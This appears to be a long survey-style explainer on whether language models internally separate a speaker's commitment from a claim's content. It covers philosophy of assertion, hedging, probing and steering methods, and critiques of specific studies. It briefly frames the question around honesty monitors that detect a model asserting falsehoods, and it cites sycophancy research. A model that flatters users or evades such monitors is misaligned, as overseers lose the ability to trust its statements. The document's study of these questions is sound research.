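# Do language models internally represent speaker commitment separately from content?

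## What does it mean to separate a speaker's commitment from the content of a claim?

Speaker commitment is how firmly a speaker vouches for the truth of what a sentence describes. Philosophers and linguists distinguish it from propositional content, which is the state of affairs the sentence describes, regardless of who says it or how firmly. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For every token it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can examine these to investigate whether the model represents commitment separately from content. This matters particularly for honesty, because a monitor meant to catch a model asserting what it represents as false must distinguish assertions from guesses, quotations and lines in a play.

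One claim about a gate can appear in several forms:

- The gate is closed.
- The gate might be closed.
- Suppose the gate is closed.
- Casey says the gate is closed.
- Sadly, the gate is closed.

A speaker who says "The gate is closed" is committed to that being true. Adding "might" makes the commitment much weaker, and adding "suppose" removes it. "Casey says" commits the speaker only to Casey having said so, and Casey may be wrong about the gate. "Sadly" leaves the commitment at full strength and adds a feeling. An experiment that treated all of these as differences of tone would be measuring several properties at once.

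### Force and content

Most later work rests on a distinction drawn by the German logician Gottlob Frege. In a fragment of 1897, translated in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he separates thinking from judging and judging from asserting. A person judges by inwardly recognising that a thought is true, and asserts by communicating that recognition. Someone can have the thought that the gate is closed without judging that it is. People often fail to tell a thought from the assertion of its truth because an ordinary declarative sentence combines the two. "It is true that the gate is closed" expresses the same thought as "The gate is closed", and any assertive force it has comes from its form as a statement, not from the word "true".

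The philosopher Peter Geach (1965) argued in *Assertion* that a proposition can be asserted in one place and unasserted in another and still be the same proposition, which he called the Frege point. This matters because inferences depend on it, as in "If the gate is closed, the van will wait; the gate is closed; so the van will wait." A speaker who has said only the "if" sentence has not asserted that the gate is closed. Yet the inference is valid, and it could not be if the words "the gate is closed" changed their content when somebody asserted them. Gilbert Ryle had argued that the "if" clause only specifies a possible statement and is not itself a statement, just as a licence to export bicycles is not a bicycle. Geach replied that the difficulty comes from the word "statement", which already implies that somebody has stated something.

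Geach also looked for an ordinary expression that regularly marks assertion and found almost none. Putting "if" in front of a declarative sentence leaves its grammar unchanged, but the sentence is no longer asserted. The exceptions are phrases such as "the fact that". Someone who asks "Is Casey aware of the fact that the gate is closed?" also asserts that the gate is closed. Anyone who writes test sentences for a model has to watch for such phrases, because the speaker may be fully committed to a clause that looks merely reported. There is disagreement over whether "know" also commits the speaker. Geach denied that "Casey knows that the gate is closed" commits the speaker to the gate's being closed, while Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, follow the linguists who class "know" as a factive verb, one that presupposes the truth of its clause.

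Force is the general name for what a speaker does with a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates it with "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut", which share one proposition but differ in force. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, writes the structure as F(p), a force F applied to a content p. He lists at least twelve ways in which speech acts differ, most of them differences in F, and warns that they do not lie along a single scale. Commitment belongs to the class he calls representatives, whose purpose is to commit the speaker, in varying degrees, to the truth of p. "I solemnly swear that Bill stole the money" and "I guess Bill stole the money" share this purpose but differ in strength, which can be zero for a bare hypothesis. Boasts and laments differ in how the matter bears on the speaker's interests, which is a separate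 dimension and the one closest to "Sadly". Frege called whatever a sentence conveys beyond the thought "colouring".

Searle adds that an insincere speaker still expresses a belief, which is why it is odd to say "I state that the gate is closed but do not believe it" (a relative of Moore's paradox). Commitment is what the speaker has publicly taken on, so a liar who says that the gate is closed is exactly as committed as an honest speaker who says so. Commitment therefore cannot be treated as a measure of belief.

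Geach attributed to Spinoza a rival to Frege's picture, in which a thought is an assertion by default and stops being one only inside a larger thought. A symposium summary from the Collège de France (2021) contrasts this view with the Frege point. Geach found the view neat but would have given it up before the Frege point. The dispute makes little difference to measurement. Whether "suppose" takes something away from an assertion or assertion adds something to a bare thought, the contrast between the asserted sentence and the one with "suppose" is the same except for its sign.

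### Two kinds of hedge

Here, a hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment. Linguists have used the term more loosely since George Lakoff introduced it in the early 1970s for expressions that make category membership fuzzy, as in "a penguin is sort of a bird". *Hedging*, a survey from the European University Viadrina, reports a distinction that Prince, Frader and Bosk proposed in 1982 after studying how physicians talk to one another. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, which changes the conditions under which the sentence is true. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which lowers the speaker's commitment without changing those conditions. Similarly, "the gate is sort of closed" can be true of a gate that is ajar, while "I think the gate is closed" describes a shut gate with less commitment.

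*Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) further divides shields into plausibility shields, such as "I think", and attribution shields, such as "according to her estimates", which pass responsibility to somebody else. A dataset that mixes approximators with both kinds of shield varies the content, the strength of the commitment and who is committed at once.

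The linguist John Skelton objected that the line between approximators and shields holds only in the abstract and describes sentences better than it describes how people use them. The Viadrina survey agrees, and notes that no word is inherently a hedge. "I think", for example, may not be a hedge when it answers "What do you think?". This makes hedges hard to find in natural speech. On transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon, Paige and colleagues trained the small language model BERT to an F1 score of 0.91, which accounts for both missed hedges and false alarms. GPT-4o, shown a few examples, reached 0.71. Skelton's objection is a serious problem for studies that label found text by searching for words, but less so for experiments in which the researchers write both versions of a sentence themselves.

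"Might" is hard to classify as either commitment or content. According to the editor's introduction to Frege's *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, Frege left possibility and necessity out of his logic because they concern the grounds for accepting a judgement and not its content. That would make "might" a marker of commitment. But in "If the gate might be closed, bring a key", "might" is inside a clause that nobody asserts, and Geach used this kind of example to show that "it is true that" does not mark assertion. By that standard, "might" looks like part of the content. Measuring activations cannot settle the question, but researchers can avoid depending on the answer by using several different hedges and checking that the result holds for each.

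### Five things that studies run together

Suppose a user tells a model they are certain the gate is closed, then asks for a line of dialogue from a nervous guard reporting on the gate. The model writes, "I think, maybe, the gate's closed?"

The content is that the gate is closed. Whether that is true depends on the state of the gate, which somebody may have opened an hour ago. Internal confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers measure it from activations or repeated samples, so if the model had a camera log and answered "closed" in 19 of 20 samples, its internal confidence would be high. Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds, which here is barely sure. Commitment also depends on who is making it. The guard is hedging, the user is certain, and the model has made no commitment.

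In ordinary human text, firm wording, justified confidence and true statements tend to occur together. Paige and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answering trivia questions hesitated more and voiced more doubt when they felt less sure of knowing the answer, and a later multiple-choice test showed that their doubts were justified. Other experiments found that listeners interpreted these signals fairly accurately. Language models learn from text with this pattern, so a classifier trained on ordinary sentences could detect any one of the three properties and still predict the other two fairly well. Whichever property researchers study, the other two are confounds because they vary with it.

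Researchers cannot separate commitment from content just by keeping the question the same, because changing the wording of commitment can also change the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 answer the same trivia questions after each of fifty expressions, from "I'm certain it's" to "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across four question sets, it answered 47% correctly after expressions that weaken a claim and 40% after expressions that strengthen one. On national capitals, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrasings. The tests date from 2023 and GPT-3 is older still, so the figures are out of date, but the problem remains. Zhou and colleagues found a plausible cause in a popular training dataset, where phrases of uncertainty tended to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites and phrases of certainty, questions. The safer design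 is a content-matched contrast, in which researchers write out the same claim in full both times and vary only the commitment.

### Whether language models assert anything

It may seem premature to look for a model's commitments before establishing that it can have any. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) set out the dispute over whether chatbots can make assertions. In favour of the view that they can, Williams and Bayne point out that developers tune chatbots to give true and informative answers, and that people keep using them because the answers are informative often enough. Chatbots also appear to switch between answering, asking, quoting and pretending. People object to a falsehood in an answer but not to the same falsehood in a short story they requested. When challenged, chatbots will defend, explain or retract a claim, as people expect asserters to do.

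Critics object that assertion requires understanding, beliefs and intentions, and an ability to track what the hearer thinks, and that chatbots lack some or all of these. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that an asserter must be open to sanction for violating norms, so losing credibility has to be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press its complaints button. The thermometer responds to complaints but has no interests they could harm, and few people would call its readings assertions.

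Williams and Bayne reject two compromises. One treats the chatbot as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to buy flour, but in an ordinary chat there is usually nobody in the father's position. The other treats the conversation as make-believe, which they think leaves too little difference between a chatbot and a calculator. They propose instead that chatbots are "proto-asserters", comparable to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day and who has some of the relevant capacities in partial form. This depends on whether assertion comes in degrees. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel say it does not, because asserting is like promising, which one either does or doesn't do. The comparison with children makes the graded view attractive, though the requirement to have interests is harder to meet by degrees than the requirement to understand.

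The question about representation arises whether or not models themselves assert anything, because even a model that asserts nothing has to continue text by people who do. After "Casey says the gate is closed", the writer may well add "but Casey is wrong". After a flat "The gate is closed", the writer is much less likely to call the claim wrong. Tracking who has vouched for what therefore helps a model predict such text. Evidence of this tracking would not show that the model itself takes on commitments, just as recording testimony does not commit a court stenographer to what the witnesses claim.

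### Activations and how researchers read them

Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. In real models these vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the methods. The example here uses two imaginary models and four sentences, with one activation per sentence.

| Sentence | Model without interaction | Model with large interaction |
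|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed | (7, 6) | (7, 8) |
| The gate might be closed | (7, 4) | (7, 2) |
| The soup is cold | (3, 6) | (3, 4) |
| The soup might be cold | (3, 4) | (3, 6) |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. For the model without interaction, the rule "call the sentence asserted if its second number is above 5" is a perfect probe for commitment.

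To find a difference-in-means direction, the researchers subtract the average activation of the hedged sentences from that of the asserted ones. Here the averages are (5, 4) and (5, 6), so the result is (0, 2), the direction in activation space along which commitment varies. The two sets of sentences should match in content, because the subtraction also captures any other difference between them. If the researchers had compared "The gate is closed" with "The soup might be cold", they would have got (4, 2), mostly because one sentence is about a gate and the other is about soup.

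Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text, to see whether its behaviour changes. Adding (0, 2) to the activation for "The soup might be cold" gives (3, 6), the activation for the flat assertion "The soup is cold". Adding (4, 2), the vector from the badly matched pair, gives (7, 6), which also changes the subject from the soup to the gate.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. The matched direction (0, 2) and the mismatched direction (4, 2) have a cosine similarity of about 0.45.

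AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random asserted sentence higher than a random hedged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If we use the second number in the model with large interaction as the score, the asserted sentences get 8 and 4, and the hedged ones get 2 and 6. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, even though the ranking is backwards within the soup sentences, where the asserted one gets 4 and the hedged one gets 6.

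### An additive test of separation

If a model keeps commitment apart from content in the simplest way, the activation for a sentence is a sum:

activation = average + content part + commitment part + interaction

The average is taken over all the sentences. The content part is the average for sentences that make one claim, minus the overall average, and the commitment part is the same difference for sentences at one level of commitment. The interaction is whatever remains, so the equation holds for any activations. The empirical claim is that the interaction is small. Nothing in Frege or Searle guarantees this, because a model could respond correctly to every hedge and still encode hedging differently for each claim.

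In the model without interaction, the overall average is (5, 5). The gate sentences average (7, 5), so the content part for the gate is (2, 0). The asserted sentences average (5, 6), so the commitment part for assertion is (0, 1). Adding both parts to the overall average gives (7, 6), the exact activation for "The gate is closed", so the interaction is zero. The same holds for the other three sentences.

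The model with a large interaction has the same overall average, content parts and commitment parts. For "The gate is closed", these again add up to (7, 6), but the activation is (7, 8), which leaves an interaction of (0, 2), twice as long as the commitment part. For "The soup is cold", the interaction is (0, −2). Hedging therefore lowers the second number for the gate sentence and raises it for the soup sentence. A researcher who reported only the average difference between asserted and hedged sentences would get (0, 2) for both models and miss these opposite effects.

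The first of four tests is whether a probe can distinguish sentences that differ in commitment but not content, such as "The gate is closed" and "The gate might be closed". Both imaginary models pass, so this test shows only that some trace of commitment is present. That trace may be shallow, because a probe can succeed by detecting the word "might". To rule this out, researchers need to test the probe on hedges that were not in its training data.

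A probe should also transfer to new content. The rule learned from the gate sentences works on the soup sentences in the model without interaction, but gets both wrong in the other model. In real systems, such failures can be partial. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies commitment in a different sense, the point at which a model settles on an answer before stating it. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, linear readouts estimated how far the model leaned towards yes or no. Within each of three prompt formats, these estimates correlated with the actual leaning at 0.93 to 0.96. A single readout trained on all three formats also did well, but performance on a format dropped when that format was left out of training.

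Steering tests the separation causally, since adding the commitment direction should make the output firmer or more tentative without changing the claim. In the model without interaction, adding the direction from the gate sentences turns the hedged soup sentence into exactly the asserted one. In the model with large interaction, the gate direction is (0, 6), and adding it to the hedged soup sentence gives (3, 12), far from the assertion at (3, 4). Steering also shows whether the model uses the information, which a probe cannot. Zhang and colleagues found that steering changed the model's measured leaning but did not reliably change the answer it wrote.

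The remaining test is to measure the interaction directly, for example by squaring each part's length, summing over the sentences, and comparing each part's share of the total variation. The interaction accounts for none of the variation in one imaginary model and 16/36, or 44%, in the other, where commitment accounts for 11%. There is no agreed threshold for a "small" interaction, but if it is larger than the commitment part, the commitment direction found for one claim is a poor guide to the direction for another.

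A low cosine similarity between a content direction and a commitment direction cannot replace these tests. Content and commitment can combine perfectly additively without their directions being orthogonal, and even two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

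## Can a speaker's degree of commitment be read from a model's activations?

Someone who asks "Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?" seems to believe that it is, but someone who asks "Do you think that Florence is packed with visitors?" does not. Jiang and de Marneffe used this pair to introduce the task of inferring speaker commitment from text in *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* (2019), and found that two leading systems of the time did poorly at it.

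Their test material was the CommitmentBank, a collection of 1,200 short passages from newspapers, fiction and recorded conversations. De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser (2019), in *The CommitmentBank*, chose passages whose final sentence uses a verb such as "think" or "know" to introduce a clause. In each, a negation, a question, an "if" or a word such as "might" stops the sentence from asserting that clause outright. At least eight people then rated how certain the speaker was that the clause was true, from −3 (certain it is false) through 0 (not certain either way) to +3 (certain it is true).

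Readers often infer what a speaker believes about a clause even when the verb above it is negated. A character who says "I didn't know she had a sense of humor" believes that she has one, but a dog owner who says "I don't know that I'd trade my dog in for the world" means that they wouldn't. Linguists class "know" as factive, yet people rated speakers as more committed, on average, to the truth of clauses under "tell" and "guess" than to those under "know". De Marneffe and colleagues concluded that the division into factive and non-factive verbs predicts very little. They also had people rate 558 of the clauses from the preceding context alone, because some events are likely regardless of what the speaker says.

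The scale combines the direction and strength of a speaker's commitment, which a probe might need to separate. A speaker at −3 is as firmly committed as one at +3, but to the opposite content. Strength is therefore the distance from zero, and a probe trained on the raw ratings would learn something closer to whether the speaker affirms or denies the content.

### What BERT learned from the ratings

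In *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) trained BERT on the CommitmentBank and six similar datasets to predict event factuality, which is how far a text presents an event as having happened. They treat event factuality as another name for speaker commitment. BERT's predictions correlated with the human ratings on the CommitmentBank at 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.59 when it was trained only on four other datasets.

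BERT's errors show which patterns it had learned. "I don't think the gate is closed" usually means that the speaker thinks it is open, and BERT learned to treat "I don't think" as a denial, but it also applied this pattern where it didn't fit. When one speaker asked another "are you saying you don't think anything should be done in the short term", people rated the speaker's commitment at 0, but BERT predicted −1.73. In another dataset, a narrator is convinced that some people will turn up at a house in Soho, then adds "but it appears I was mistaken". People rated the narrator's commitment at −2, but BERT predicted 0.98, similar to its predictions for other sentences with "convinced".

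Two linguistically trained annotators examined the 55 CommitmentBank passages that BERT got most wrong. In 34 of them, the speaker's degree of commitment depended on the surrounding context. BERT dates from 2018, and far larger models may handle such passages better. The experiment also provides little evidence about what BERT represented beforehand, because Jiang and de Marneffe fine-tuned it, adjusting its weights on the labelled examples. A probe uses only the model's existing activations and doesn't change its weights.

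### Choosing "may" or "has to"

One way to test newer models is to check whether they can match expressions to situations. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) starts from a scheme that the linguist Kasper Boye based on a comparison of many languages. The scheme divides the meaning of expressions like "may" and "I doubt" into evidence and commitment. Evidence is direct, as when the speaker saw the event, or indirect, through inference or somebody's report. Commitment ranges from full through partial to neutral support for the claim. English speakers convey these meanings with adjectives, adverbs such as "probably", verbs such as "believe", and auxiliaries such as "may" and "must".

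Li and colleagues wrote 150 short stories that control what evidence the reader has. In one type, a toy is in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy "has to" be in the blue box. If it rules out only red, the toy "may" be there. Later work has reused these stories to study how models generate these words. Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters chose the correct word 80% to 95% of the time, and models with 7 to 8 billion did so 51% to 72% of the time. Both groups did better on "has to" than on "may".

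Scoring the two versions of each story together shows whether a model's answer changes with the evidence. Qwen2-7B answered 51.2% of single questions correctly but got both versions right in only 2.4% of pairs. With two possible answers, those figures imply that it gave the same answer to both versions about 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B got both right in 90.7% of pairs.

The models did worse at choosing among "I know", "I believe" and "I doubt" in stories where one character moves an object while another is away. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 73%, and no model got all eight statements about a story right in more than 5.6% of stories. The models were much better on statements about where the object was than on statements about where a character would look for it. Scoring may account for part of this gap, because the expected verb for a well-supported prediction about a character is "believe",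 but a confident person might reasonably say "know".

Li and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, despite the word "Representations" in the paper's title. A model's activations could contain usable information about commitment even when the model chooses the wrong word, so these results don't show whether commitment can be read from activations.

### Hedging layer by layer

In *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025) examined the activations of three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They took 3,114 sentences, blanked out a modal word in each, and offered a firm and a weak replacement, such as "A) Must B) Might". One copy of the prompt ended with the answer A and the other with B. At each layer, they measured the distance between the two copies' activations at the final token and averaged it over all pairs. In the Llama model, this distance grew from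 about 2.7 in the first layer to 32 in the last, and it rose similarly in the other models. Sridhar and colleagues concluded that later layers increasingly encode uncertainty.

The design does not support that conclusion. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the last letter, and the activation comes from that letter. In the printed examples, A is always the firm option, so the distances could reflect the difference between firm and weak wording or just the difference between A and B. Activations also tend to get longer in later layers, and doubling the length of every activation would double the distances between them. Sridhar and colleagues report no comparison pair whose options differ in wording but not in commitment, such as "A) companies B) firms", which would have shown how much of the rise is unrelated to hedging.

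They also used principal component analysis to plot each layer's activations along the two main axes of variation. Firm and weak prompts formed separate clusters, which swapped sides in some later layers. They interpreted the swap as a reorganisation of meaning, but principal component analysis leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary, so clusters can swap sides between layers without anything changing in the model.

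The sentences are also a problem. The paper describes them as clinical, but they come from a dataset of persuasive claims, such as the claim that governments and technology companies "must do more" to protect privacy. "Must" expresses a duty here, so replacing it with "might" changes the content of the claim as well as the speaker's commitment to it.

### Evidence strength in clinical claims

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) is a much larger study with better controls. It examined whether models represent how well research supports a medical claim. This is the evidence half of Boye's scheme, except that the grade comes from reviewers or a scoring system, not from the speaker. Strength of evidence can differ from the speaker's commitment. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is a full commitment even if it rests on one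 small trial, and a cautious author may write "may lower" after several large ones. The two still tend to be related, because careful writers try to match their wording to the evidence.

Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short claims from six public sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale of high, moderate, low and very low support. The grades come from three frameworks, plus a set of 395 medical practices that later trials overturned. Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trials, supplied 19,870 of the graded claims, or 96%. Its grades reflect each trial's risk of bias relative to the other trials, which may not be evident from a sentence about the trial's findings.

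Tayebi Arasteh trained a linear probe on each of 22 openly available models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to predict each claim's grade from the activation at its last token. The median AUROC was 71.8%, where 50% is chance, and every model's probe beat one trained on shuffled labels. The smallest model had the highest AUROC, at 75.7%.

The models could not state the grades when asked. Without examples, 16 of the 22 models gave usable answers, and their median accuracy was 22%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The probe reached 47%, but accuracy overstates its advantage because almost half of the test claims are graded "low", so always answering "low" would score 48.5%. Rank correlation with the true grade is a fairer measure, and the probe still does better, at 0.34 compared with −0.03 for the models' answers.

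The probe was also trained on 14,425 labelled claims, while the models were given either no examples or eight and had no way to determine where Trialstreamer draws its boundaries. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that other prompts or light fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

The controls then test what the probe was reading.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 71.8% |
| Word and character counts only | 78.9% |
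| Activations, within a single source | 59.9% |
| Activations, tested on new topics | 58.0% |
| Activations, tested on a new grading framework | 52.0% |

In the lexical control, which is the most damaging, a classifier that used only counts of words and short strings of characters predicted the grades better than the probe did from activations. Hedges alone do not explain this, because the probe beat a classifier based on claim length, hedge density and word frequency by 11.3 points. The useful information was probably in the wider vocabulary of each claim, which reflects things like its topic and the style of its source.

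A probe given both the activations and the word-count score did 5.6 points worse than word counts alone. This suggests that the probe was overfitting, since a well-fitted classifier could have ignored the activations and kept the better score. Overfitting might also help explain why small models did best, as their shorter activation vectors give a probe fewer numbers to fit. Tayebi Arasteh offers another explanation, that small models stay closer to surface word statistics. This probe found nothing beyond the words, but the activations could still contain more.

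Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the activations could order similarly worded claims with different grades, where word counts did poorly. The activations did worse than word counts at every level of similarity. The decisive test would compare nearly identical claims with different grades, but the corpus contained almost none, so it could not be run.

For the cross-framework control, Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two grading frameworks and tested it on the third, where it performed at chance. A general representation of evidence strength should have transferred better, but the frameworks measure slightly different things, and at most 346 claims remain for training when Trialstreamer is held out.

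Evidence grade can also be confounded with truth. In the full collection, the direction for evidence grade predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 84.2%. When Tayebi Arasteh built a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the AUROC dropped to 50.4%, about chance. A correlation in the data can therefore easily be mistaken for a shared representation.

Tayebi Arasteh's study is weaker evidence that models represent a claim's grade separately from its truth. In the balanced set, nearly all the low-grade claims come from one source and the high-grade claims from others. A direction that only identified the source would therefore predict grade almost perfectly and truth at chance, and the grade probe did score 99.9% on this set. Tayebi Arasteh also reports that the grade and truth directions are at right angles, but that is common for unrelated directions in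 spaces this large. In the cleanest test, a probe for truth among low-grade claims alone scored 58.5% on 34 claims.

Steering also did not support the idea of a general evidence direction. In six models, pushing activations along it changed the certainty the models expressed no more reliably than pushing them along a random direction.

### Could the probe just be detecting "might"?

Word counts worked well in the clinical study, which strengthens the worry that a commitment probe merely detects words such as "might". Models do represent more about modal words than their spelling. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) studied "may" and "must", which can each express either an inference or a rule. "Alex must be at school" is a confident inference if Alex's bed is empty, and a statement of duty if his parents will not let him stay at home. Only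 the inference commits the speaker to Alex actually being at school.

Başar and colleagues used 160 short texts containing "may" or "must", after 25 adults had confirmed the intended senses. The texts came in two versions, with the same modal clause but different preceding words that pointed to one sense or the other. They averaged the model's vectors for the modal word in each sense, then assigned each new case to the closer average. This method identified the right sense 93% to 100% of the time in RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and 38% to 74% of the time in four small models trained on far less text.

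A detector for the word "must" could not do this, because "must" appears in both versions. But the contexts differ, so the vector might reflect earlier words about rules or permission. The experiment also compares kinds of meaning, not degrees of commitment, so it does not show that "may" and "perhaps" share a representation of weak commitment.

To show that a model represents commitment itself rather than particular hedging phrases, researchers would need to compare sentences that match in content but differ in commitment, and vary how the hedges are worded. They could train a probe on "The gate might be closed" and "Perhaps the gate is closed", each paired with "The gate is closed", then test it on "I wouldn't swear to it, but the soup is cold", where both the hedge and the claim are new. If even a probe trained on many hedges failed such a test, that would suggest the model represents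 each hedging phrase separately.

Success would still leave some doubt, because models learn similar vectors for words that appear in similar places. A probe trained on "might" could transfer to "possibly" because the two words are near-synonyms. The test therefore also needs sentences in which the words and the commitment come apart:

- "Casey might be late, but the gate is closed" contains a hedge, yet the speaker is fully committed to the gate being closed.
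- "I was certain the gate was closed, until I walked through it" contains a strong expression of certainty, yet the speaker now denies the claim.

If the probe's score followed the speaker's position on the gate in such cases, and a word-count classifier trained on the same sentences failed, word detection would no longer be a good explanation for the probe's score.

*SWAY* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with the user), offers a template for varying the wording of prompts. It sorts prompts by commitment level, clause type, grammatical construction and whether the wording is positive or negative. The three commitment levels are possibility, probability and certainty, with markers such as "maybe", "probably" and "certainly". The constructions include tag questions, such as "The gate is closed, isn't it?". The study measures only models' answers, but researchers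 could apply a probe to a model's activations on the same kind of prompts.

### What a hedge does to a truth probe

A truth probe that tracks content should give "The gate is closed" and "I think the gate is closed" similar scores, because the claim about the gate is equally true in both. If adding "I think" changes the score, the score depends partly on commitment or sentence form.

Fajardo (2024) tested this directly in a small Stanford course project, *An Inside Look Into How LLMs Fail to Express Complete Certainty*. Fajardo trained truth probes on activations from the model Mistral 7B, using plain statements about topics such as animals and companies. On topics left out of training, average accuracy at the best layer was 67%. When Fajardo put "I am X% certain that" in front of the test statements, with X set to 0, 70, 90 or 100, accuracy at that layer fell to between 53% and 55%, and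 the value of X made almost no difference.

Adding a prefix therefore disrupted the probe, but the degree of certainty it expressed apparently made no difference. Fajardo suggests that the probe had overfitted to the sentence structure of its training data. The project did not include a control prefix such as "It is Tuesday, and", which lengthens the sentence and leaves the speaker fully committed. "The notice on the wall says today that" also has no bearing on certainty, but it would not be a clean check because it attributes the claim to someone else.

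Accuracy also doesn't show whether a prefix shifted a probe's scores or scrambled their ranking. Suppose a probe gives true statements a score of 0.7 and false ones 0.3, and labels anything above 0.5 as true. If a prefix adds 0.3 to every score, the probe labels everything true and its accuracy on a balanced set drops to 50%, even though it still ranks every true statement above every false one. AUROC would stay at 1 in that case but fall if the prefix scrambled the ranking. Someone using the probe as a monitor could correct the shift by moving the threshold, but that wouldn't fix a scrambled ranking.

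Fajardo also trained new probes on statements with 24 verbal prefixes, half affirming the claim and half rejecting it. After longer training, accuracy at the same layer was about 55% for the prefixes with 70%, 90% and 100%, and 51% for the one with 0%. The difference is small, and it is hard to interpret because Fajardo reversed the true and false labels whenever the training prefix rejected a claim, which taught the probes to combine the claim's truth with the speaker's stance on it.

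Hedges do affect the verdicts that models give in words. In *On Fact and Frequency*, Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) rewrote claims about climate change that three models had correctly called false, using several kinds of uncertain wording. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, stopped calling the claim false in about 25% of cases. Hedging may not have caused all of these changes, because any answer other than "false" counted as a change and the experiment did not test rewordings that kept the same level of certainty.

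Phrases such as "It is believed that" had the largest effect, changing the verdict about half the time. Van de Sande and colleagues point out that these phrases can create a new claim about what people believe, and that claim may well be true. A model that stops answering "false" may therefore be classifying the new claim correctly, without representing the original claim any differently.

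## What inside a model controls how certain it sounds?

"Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" give the same answer to a question about English cities, but the second commits the speaker less. When a model answers, something in its activations must determine which of the two it writes. Researchers test whether a vector controls this by steering with it and checking whether the answers become firmer or more tentative. A vector that controls only commitment should leave the content of the answers unchanged, but few experiments have checked this carefully.

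### Scoring how certain an answer sounds

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty from the listener's side:

verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

P is the claim, U is what the speaker says, and C is the context, such as the question. If a listener who hears "Bournemouth" gives the claim a probability of 0.9, the answer's verbal uncertainty is 0.1. If the listener hears "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" and gives the claim a probability of only 0.6, the verbal uncertainty is 0.4. Taken literally, the formula also includes the listener's prior knowledge of English cities. In practice, a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored each answer on its wording alone, and each question's score was the average over several sampled answers.

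The judge's instructions mix commitment with content. Their scored examples answer a question about the episode of a television series in which a character becomes a profiler. An answer that names episode 2 but contains "I'm not really sure", "I think" and "may" gets 0.6 for decisiveness. An answer that says it was the first or second episode, without hedging, gets 0.5. The second answer expresses full commitment to a vaguer claim, yet it scores lower than a precise claim hedged three times. An answer that declines the question gets 0, although it makes no claim. A rise in verbal uncertainty can therefore mean more hedges, vaguer answers or more refusals.

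Human raters also need careful definitions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two authors sorted models' replies into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.498 on the first attempt and 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the replies again. Their scheme puts a plain declarative sentence in the same class as one with "likely", and reserves "assertive" for sentences with words such as "definitely".

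### One vector for hedging

Ji and colleagues worked with three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and three sets of short factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA). They asked each model to answer in a sentence and to hedge if it was unsure, then ranked the questions by verbal uncertainty and kept the two extremes. For each of these questions, they recorded the activation at the question's last token, before the model had written any of its answer. At each layer they computed a difference in means:

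direction = mean activation for uncertain questions − mean activation for certain questions

They scaled the resulting vector to a length of 1. To steer the model, they added α times this vector to the activations of all tokens in the middle and later layers. A positive α made the answers more uncertain and a negative α made them less uncertain, with larger values having larger effects. This held for all three models, though Qwen responded much less because its activations are longer, so a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less.

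The direction also transferred between question sets. Vectors from the three sets had high cosine similarity from the middle layers onwards, and the TriviaQA vector raised and lowered uncertainty on the other two. A language model judge had both selected the questions and scored the results, so Ji and colleagues also built a vector without the judge, by measuring how closely each answer resembled a list of phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but...". That vector worked too. The list also includes "I simply don't know" and "No idea, sorry", so this check doesn't separate hedging from refusing either.

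Ji and colleagues concluded from these results that a single linear feature governs verbal uncertainty. The main weakness is that the certain and uncertain sets contain different questions. Llama declined in all ten samples to say which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding. A question like that would go in the uncertain set, while questions about famous people and places would tend to go in the certain one. The vector therefore also captures how obscure the subject is and how hard the question is, just as comparing "The gate is closed" with "The soup might be cold" also captures the change of subject.

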